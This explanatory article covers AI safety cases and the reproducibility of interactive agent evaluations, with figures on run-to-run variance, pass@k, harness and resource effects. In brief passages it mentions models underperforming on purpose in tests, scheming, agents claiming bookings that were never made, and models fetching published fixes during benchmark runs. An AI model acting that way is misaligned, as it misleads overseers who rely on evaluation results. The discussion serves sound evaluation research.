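# Interactive evaluations as evidence in AI safety cases, and the problem of reproducing them

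## Safety cases, interactive evaluations and what "reproducible" means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and AI developers and government institutes have begun to work out how to write them for the most capable AI models. Much of the evidence about these models comes from interactive evaluations, in which a model acts over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer or talking with a customer. Each step depends on how the environment or the other participants responded to earlier ones, so two runs of the same test can unfold quite differently. Anyone who uses the results in a safety case therefore has to decide what counts as reproducing them and how much error is acceptable for the decision being made.

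### What a safety case contains

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, link their later spread to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that following design rules was enough to make a plant safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the definition in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one environment. A safety case therefore may not hold if the application or environment changes. For example, a case for a model that users reach through the developer's servers does not cover the same model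 once anyone can download it, because the developer can no longer switch it off.

The developer usually writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues describe a practice in which everyone assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish are company-wide policies for managing risk, while a safety case concerns one system and has to explain why following the policy makes that system safe enough. Critics in other industries have complained that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

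Writers of safety cases often use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help a novice attack a power station". Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, such as a test result, a proof or an expert's opinion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim. Writers also add defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the reasoning if true.

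### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through these parts for hacking. Their template is for an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with no safeguards. They chose it as the simplest and best understood kind of argument, and the one developers mostly relied on at the time. The table follows the main line of the argument downwards, with a defeater they name at each step.

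| Step | Claim | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | A new kind of attack could do harm faster than monitoring can catch it. |
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical national infrastructure. | Some attack methods are secret for reasons of national security, so the list of risk models may have gaps. |
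| Proxy tasks | The model stays below the apprentice's level on two sets of exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. | Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on. |
| Test result | In the chosen test setup, the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. | Some attackers may have better tools or training data, and so get more out of the model. |

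In the second row, a technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst, with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, so a program can score each attempt as solved or not.

Two kinds of inference, decomposition and substitution, connect the rows. Goemans and colleagues split cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and conventional attacks into separate risk models. They also substitute a claim about exercises for a claim about real attacks. The substitution is less secure because it extrapolates from exercises to power stations, whereas the split into conventional and novel attacks is complete by definition. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the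 Ministry of Defence's guidance, ranks arguments that go beyond the available evidence below deductive ones. To support the extrapolation, Goemans and colleagues ask for experiments that measure how well real people of each level do on the exercises. They concede that volunteers in a study may lack an attacker's motives and constraints.

The bottom row also needs support, since a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Elicitation means drawing out the strongest performance a model can produce, through better prompts, tools or further training. The template calls for a claim that elicitation was adequate and that the model did not underperform on purpose, and for independent reviewers to see the records of individual runs. AISI likewise argues that, in general, a failed search for danger is useful evidence only alongside a positive argument that the search was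 reliable.

The top-level claim doesn't define "unacceptable" with a number. In their own sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative threshold, calling a risk unacceptable if the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year. Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a threshold because tying evaluation results to a number would, in their view, suggest a rigour that nobody could yet deliver. That seems right for a handful of hacking exercises, but it leaves the reviewer to judge how far below the baseline a score must fall.

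More testing can resolve only some defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for an AI agent inside a company, building on a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming. One defeater in its table is that two claims rest on the same proxy-evaluation method rather than on independent evaluations, which a second test by another method could address. Another is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they keep using the agent. The paper leaves this one open because no further evidence or argument would resolve it. It adds that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own, but do less damage to a case that also relies on oversight and other safeguards.

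### Tests in which the model acts

In an interactive evaluation, such as a capture-the-flag exercise attempted by an agent, the model's actions affect the situations it faces later. If the agent deletes a file, for example, it has to do without that file at the next step. The evaluator therefore fixes the starting point and the rules, but not the situations that the model will face. In the older question-and-answer test, the evaluator writes every question in advance, a grader compares each answer with a key, and a wrong answer doesn't change the next question.

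*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, illustrates the parts of an interactive evaluation with a small coding task. The agent has to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The model is the trained network that reads text and produces the next action. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the instructions and tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests), carries out each action and returns the result. The environment is everything the agent acts on, which here means the program's files, its tests and its security log. A run goes from the first instruction to the score. During a run, the agent might read the login code, change it, see a test fail and change it again. The trajectory is the complete record of those steps. Automatic tests then check that the page rejects empty passwords,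 another check looks for the blocked attempt in the log, and a judge model (a language model that scores another model's work) can rate the quality of the code.

In its guide, Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic also notes that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. A safety case is often about the model, which other people will run in other harnesses, so the argument must also extrapolate from the tested harness to those.

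The coding task has one agent with tools, the simplest arrangement. Other tests put a second model in the environment. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, one model plays a customer of a shop or an airline while the agent under test handles the request. Anthropic uses auditing agents similarly, to put a model under pressure in long, adversarial conversations. In open-ended interactions like these, an agent can also find solutions that the scoring doesn't cover. On a flight-booking problem in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, but it failed the test as written.

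An evaluation may also place several agents in a shared setting to study harm that comes from the group. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 15 such scenarios, including failures such as competition for scarce resources and messages whose meaning drifts as agents pass them on. The researchers kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed, varied only factors such as who could talk to whom or what incentives applied, and repeated each condition over several trials in a deterministic environment. They describe the resulting signals as reproducible, but presumably did not mean that every trial would produce the same conversation, since they needed repeated trials to obtain those signals.

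### Three meanings of "reproducible"

In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) surveyed more than a dozen definitions of reproducibility and found that they differ on who must repeat the experiment, what must stay the same and what counts as the same result. Gundersen proposes that independent investigators should be able to reach the same conclusion by following the original team's documentation. Under this definition, a repeated experiment can match the original in its raw outcome, in the analysis of that outcome, or only in the conclusion. Each kind of match has a rough counterpart in interactive evaluations.

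In the strictest sense, an evaluation is reproducible if rerunning it produces the same transcript. With a conventional program, fixing the seed (the number that determines its random choices) is often enough. Agent runs are harder to repeat. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice from a model's output.

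A looser demand is that fresh runs give the same statistics. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering work on electricity grids, reconciles the two demands by separating a deterministic task from a probabilistic agent. The task is deterministic once the benchmark's makers release the simulator version, the settings, the fault definitions and the scoring code. Anyone who feeds a recorded trajectory into the simulator should then get the same score, which lets a reviewer check the environment and the grading. This does not show what the agent would do next time, because random sampling, the timing of tool calls and silent updates to a model on a company's servers can all change its actions. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* therefore calls an agent's result reproducible when repeated independent runs give statistically stable values of the chosen measures.

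In one of their tasks, an agent had to repair a faulty model of a solar plant by changing four control settings, with at most five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in ten runs out of ten, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In its successful runs, Haiku typically needed two changes but occasionally used all five, so the success rate can be steady while the transcripts differ. But ten runs are few for judging whether a success rate is steady. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would score ten out of ten about a third of the time, so the gap between ten and nine is weak evidence that one model is more reliable than another.

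For a safety case, the most useful requirement is that another team reach the same conclusion with its own setup. In a second task from Zhang and colleagues, ranking dangerous faults on a grid, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed all ten runs, mainly because of problems with tool execution in the simulation software rather than poor judgement about the faults. More runs in the same harness might well reproduce the score of zero every time, but another team, or an attacker, could connect the tools differently and find that the model was capable of more.

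Gundersen observes that the more code and data a team shares, the easier its experiment is to repeat and the less general the repetition is. Running the same program on the same hardware shows only that someone else can run it. A second team that writes its own harness and tasks is more likely to get a different answer, and it may be hard to find out why. If the two teams' answers agree, the conclusion no longer depends on one team's choices.

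### Decision-grade evidence

How closely results must agree depends on how they will be used. The term "decision-grade" has no settled definition. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, use it for evaluation that starts from the deployment decision and the setting, in place of generic performance scores. A more precise working definition for safety cases is that evidence is decision-grade when its remaining error would not change the decision it supports.

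Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking exercises. Suppose also that chance and the choice of harness could together shift the score by eight points. The same test is then decision-grade if the model scores 10 percent but not if it scores 35 percent, because an eight-point shift could take 35 percent past the threshold. The error can also include more than noise. In an example from Holmes and colleagues, a rail operator considers a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool may sway recruiters through which applications they see first, and no test of the model alone would reveal this, however often it was repeated.

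The stakes matter as well as the margin. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how strong evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Inductive Risk* notes that several authors have forcefully criticised this argument as an account of scientific reasoning. The argument is harder to reject for safety cases, because they exist to inform a choice between deploying and waiting. Defence guidance from ASEMS already calls for safety cases in proportion to the complexity and risk of the system, from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the extensive requirements of a nuclear licence.

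*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) turns the idea into a formula. Let *L* be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and let *O*₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. A series of tests without a failure multiplies those odds by a ratio Λ₀: the probability of such a clean record from an unsafe model, divided by its probability from a safe one. Deploying has the lower expected cost when the new odds, *O*₀Λ₀, are no greater than 1/*L*. The clean record must therefore push Λ₀ down to

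τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*₀).

If the prior odds are even and an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01. To distinguish an unsafe model that fails once in 100 trials from one that fails half as often, the evaluator then needs at least 915 trials without a failure. The minimum rises to 9,204 if the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 trials, and to 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. The authors consider 915 trials well within reach of existing practice and 92,097 out of reach.

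Making the failure a hundred times rarer multiplies the number of trials needed by about a hundred, but making a mistake a hundred times worse, with the odds still even, only doubles it, because the number grows with the logarithm of *L*.

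## Why repeated runs of the same agent differ

Repeated runs of one agent on one task can end differently even when the evaluator changes nothing between them. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks the model's words partly at random. Some comes from rounding in the hardware, which can change the output even when random selection is turned off. An agent also acts on its own earlier output, so a small difference early in a run can change the rest of it.

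### Random sampling and what a seed fixes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. With temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

The software then draws a token according to these probabilities. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one about 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

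The sampling temperature affects how far an evaluator can trust a single reply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused requests. The verdict from one reply matched the verdict from five replies 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent of the time at temperature 1.0. The five replies included that one reply, so agreement with a fresh set would probably be a little lower.

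The draws are pseudo-random, so the same seed always produces the same series of draws. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed will reproduce a text if the evaluator resets the generator to that seed, repeats the same sequence of sampling calls, and keeps the model and the numerical conditions the same. Sending the same prompt twice without a reset isn't enough, because the second call starts further along the series. In an agent run, even one extra token in a reply changes the numbers used for every later reply that draws on the same series. The environment may also make random choices, such as where objects start, and these need their own seed.

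When all these conditions hold, anyone with the same setup can repeat a run by using the same seed, which helps a reviewer checking a log or a developer looking for a bug. But a fixed seed samples only one path. Suppose that in one run out of ten, an agent deletes files it should leave alone. With a single fixed seed, the evaluator would see the deletion either every time or never, and would learn no more about the rate from a hundred repeats than from the first run. Estimating the rate requires many different seeds. If the evaluator records them, others can still replay any of the runs.

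### Differences that remain at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw, the same prompt often gives different text, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

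The order of the steps changes from one run to the next because servers process several users' requests together in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Rounding doesn't explain the change in order, since in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics processor that repeatedly multiplies the same two matrices returns exactly the same result each time. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the lab calls varying server load the primary reason that nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic.

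The lab also wrote replacement routines whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* posted on OpenAI's community forum, 1,000 repeats of one prompt produced 80 different completions with vLLM, a common program for serving models, and 1,000 identical completions with the new routines, which ran more slowly.

Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can get exact repeats. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares a self-hosted setup with similar controls to a hosted service on τ²-bench. The self-hosted setup reproduced all 34 model calls and both whole episodes tested. The hosted model, given identical requests and the same seed, reproduced none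 of four calls. Four calls is a very small sample, and the host may have discarded the seed.

Evaluators can't set many commercial models to temperature 0. In tests for *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), two OpenAI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the setting, while Google's Gemini models accepted but ignored it. An intermediary can also hide the fact that a model doesn't support a setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned a normal answer with no error when GPT-5.5 was sent a temperature of 1.5, which it does not support. "Temperature 0" in a test report may therefore describe the setting the evaluators requested rather than what the model did. A few matching replies don't settle the question either. The medical device paper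 notes that five identical replies rule out only a chance above 45 percent that any one reply will differ.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use a language model to write a small program simulating their surroundings. The researchers sent one request for such a program, identical to the last byte, 50 times through OpenRouter with a fixed seed. It asked for a simulation of a world of stackable blocks, so they could check each program against the true rules in all 423,360 combinations of state and action. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 (36 percent) were exactly right. If the seed had fixed the output, either all of them would have been right or none. When the researchers varied the seed, 14 of 25 (56 percent) were right, and chance could plausibly explain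 the difference. The test can't show whether the variation under a fixed seed came from a discarded seed or from server load, but in either case an outside evaluator can't rely on the seed to reproduce the output.

An error in one of these programs could make an agent fail a whole episode. In the full system, which refines its programs over several rounds, agents with an exactly correct program solved 95 percent of their block-stacking episodes, while agents with an incorrect one solved none. Every incorrect program had the same mistake about what happens at the edge of the world.

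### How a small difference grows during a run

An agent's harness adds each reply and tool result to the model's input, so one changed word alters the probabilities of everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automatic tests check the repair. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training in coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent that the researchers wrote and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. They tested each pairing at the model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 configurations, producing 60,000 trajectories.

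The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
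| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier is the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs in a configuration, and a developer who ran the benchmark once could have reported any of the ten scores. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less steady. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may underestimate what a model can do, which is the more dangerous error in an inability argument.

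The standard deviations would be larger on a smaller benchmark, because chance successes and failures cancel out less over fewer tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would grow to about 5.3 points on 40 tasks with the same mix of difficulty.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token, starting after the shared instructions, to find where they first differed. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the median first difference came at token 5, about 0.5 percent of the way through the trajectory. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference but did not prevent it. The median moved to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B.

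In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change the part of the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to "search for" the relevant class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. In the first run, the model assumed which file held the class, searched only there, and later inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and wrote a fix that passed the tests. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a difference in wording decides the outcome.

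Many differences between runs are harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences among the 1,140 runs came from the models. Average similarity between repeated runs, where 1 means identical, was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The final replies matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

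Where the sequence of tools was consistent across runs (0.90 or above), 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent elsewhere. Variation in the tools' arguments had no detectable relation to correctness, perhaps because much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Hard tasks could make an agent both less consistent and less accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that an inconsistent sequence causes failure. Yagubyan also found that 60 percent of first differences between runs came in the first two steps. Even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so this is less striking than the early differences in the much longer coding runs.

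### Success at least once and success every time

An average score doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves half the tasks from one that solves every task half the time. Two other measures do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Suppose an evaluator runs each of *N* tasks *m* times, and task *i* succeeds *c*ᵢ times. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates are

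pass@k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^k = (1/*N*) Σᵢ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*).

Suppose an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs, and *k* = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only successes. The task therefore contributes 21/252, or about 0.08, to the sum for pass^5. It contributes 1 to the sum for pass@5, because only three runs failed and any five must include a success.

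Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, scores 34.4 percent on one attempt, 52.9 percent for at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5 percent for five successes in five (pass^5). The difference between the last two figures, 37.4 percent, is the share of cases in which five attempts would give a mixture of successes and failures. The average alone doesn't determine these figures. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, pass@5 would be 88 percent and pass^5 only 0.5 percent. The reported figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

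Pass@k suits claims about capability because an attacker who can retry needs only one success, particularly if it is easy to tell when an attempt has worked, as with the hidden strings in capture-the-flag exercises. An inability argument that relied on the 34.4 percent figure would understate what this agent offers someone with five tries. The evaluator should set *k* to the number of attempts the attacker in the risk model could make.

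Pass^k suits a claim about dependable behaviour, for example that an agent will respect its permissions every time it does a certain job. The chance of behaving safely in all *k* runs equals one minus the chance of misbehaving in at least one, so an evaluator can also count harmful actions as "successes" and report pass@k for them. Both formulas require *k* to be no larger than *m*, so ten runs per task can't directly support a claim about a thousand uses. The number of runs needed for such a claim must be calculated separately.

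### How consistent newer agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier team had checked for errors. They defined twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness to changed conditions, safety and the predictability of failures. To measure outcome consistency, they take the share *p* of runs in which an agent solves a task and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task's value is 1 if the agent always or never solves it, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

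An agent that fails every task would score a perfect 1, so the metric means little without the success rate. Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. On a task with a true success rate of one half, the metric should be 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, to isolate causes of variation other than sampling. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so their results mix variation from sampling with variation from other causes. Outcome consistency was low across all the models. Agents varied less in the kinds of action they took than in the order of those actions, and their use of tokens and computing varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton HAL's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same team, attributes this to larger models having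 more solution paths open to them. That is plausible, but the comparison between models doesn't test it.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months of releases, although recent models broke the rules much less often. The combined reliability score excludes safety because an average can hide rare but severe failures, and a safety case should also keep the two separate for this reason.

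The intraclass correlation also measures consistency. It is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. TrustAgenticAI reports values from about 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, so at the low end, about 70% of the variation came from rerunning the same tasks.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models many more times per task, with 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They used Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test environment in which every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records and a program checks their final state. The percentages below for Qwen3.8-27B come from Li and colleagues, and the others come from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*.

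| Model | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 | 91.12 | 25.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 89.35 | 10.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91 | 70.02 | 13.81 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66 | 84.22 | 3.16 |

GPT-5.4 passed all 20 attempts on 128 tasks and failed all 20 on 45. On the other 334, about two thirds of the benchmark, a single run could have been either a pass or a fail. Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same on one attempt, 66.50 percent, but passed all 20 attempts on 47.53 percent of the tasks, nearly twice GPT-5.4's share. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 also score about the same as each other on one attempt, but Kimi finds a solution to more of the tasks, while Opus 4.6 repeats its successes more often. Kimi's 84 percent would matter to a reviewer worried about misuse, while one deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised would care more about the last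 column. Some of the inconsistency may come from the second language model that plays the customer or employee.

The two accounts of Thinkingbox also give different average single-attempt scores for four of the models in both. The gap is widest for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Microsoft reports 37.91 percent and Li and colleagues report 32.09 percent. Each figure is an average of about 10,000 attempts over the same number of tasks, so chance alone should move it by less than about a point. Something in the setup probably changed between the two sets of runs, and more repetitions within either set would not have revealed the change.

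## How the environment, the harness and the budget change the result

A test's setup includes the computer the agent works on. An agent with a command line can install software, browse the web and run its own tests, and any of these steps can fail because the machine is too small or a website has changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* therefore treats the computing environment as part of what the test measures, so agents with different amounts of memory and time are in effect taking different tests.

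### When extra memory starts to help the agent

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster. The benchmark has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model, and it recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed that amount to each container (the isolated workspace for one run) and shut the container down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run that was going well. The service behind the leaderboard let containers exceed the limit temporarily.

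In February 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. Cluster errors fell from 5.8 percent under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5 percent with no cap. Up to the threefold setting, the success rate didn't change detectably, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold setting and no cap, errors fell by 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole rise. The agents were using the extra memory to solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had prevented. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement.

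Memory limits can favour some models over others. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models first install many data science packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limits affect scores less when tasks need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

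Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed resource allocation for each task and a higher limit at which the system shuts the container down. The two should be close enough that scores at either level differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this test and removed about two thirds of the crashes. Evaluators need enough runs to apply the rule, because with only a few, noise would hide the effect of almost any limit. The rule suits comparisons between models better than arguments that a model can't do something. An attacker can rent a bigger machine, so a developer making such an argument should test the model with generous resources.

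### Faulty tasks and tasks that go out of date

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had already gone through human review, automated checks and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release. They used AI agents to collect users' complaints and records of earlier runs, rerun the reference solutions and propose repairs, and human maintainers decided what to change. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. In one of those 16, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. Another type of fault, found in 12 tasks, was that they no longer worked properly because something outside the benchmark had changed. Eight tasks had problems with the environment, such as too little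 memory.

The 12 tasks that had changed since release are cases of drift. They relied on software packages, online services or web pages that other people maintain. An incompatible package release or a change to a website can make a task impossible even if nobody edits the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues found that rerunning the reference solution caught every case of drift in the audit. That check would not catch a change that makes a task easier, such as someone posting the answer online. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that in 71 percent of early trials in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access, the models fetched the published fix for the software they were supposed to repair. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. Freezing packages and web pages prevents drift but makes the test less like the live internet that an agent would work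 on.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original benchmark and the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and scores rose by up to 12 points. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. Much of the change came from five tasks whose old tests had rejected valid solutions. Success rates on these tasks rose from 15 percent or less to more than 50 percent, and on one of them from 5 to 80 percent. Repairs also lowered some scores. The success rate on a typesetting task fell from 53 to 37 percent after the maintainers fixed an environment that had given credit for wrong answers.

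The stable rankings are reassuring for someone choosing between models, but the 12-point shift matters more for a safety case that compares one model's score with a fixed threshold.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the resource limits for version 4.0 using Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with plenty of headroom, then chose limits that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including two with public solutions and two that the latest models solved every time. They now require new runs after any change to the agent's environment, including its resource limits.

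### The harness

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard one. When Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits to 32 times the original, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of the apparent difference in capability therefore arose because the models worked more slowly in Terminus-2.

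Estimates of the harness effect vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results on a small set of software repairs, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in one harness and 34 percent in another, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and found much smaller effects. On 45 hard repairs, a median of 13 percent of tasks changed outcome when they switched harnesses, and the median was the same when they reran the same harness. On a larger set of 445 repairs, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

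The two sets of results are compatible. The large gaps are between SWE-agent, a harness built for software repair, and a general-purpose harness, whereas Liu and Han compared three mature coding products. Even among those, they found exceptions that depended on the model. OpenCode, one of the three, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led one of them by 14 points on the hard tasks. An evaluator can't assume that a harness that works well with one model will work well with another.

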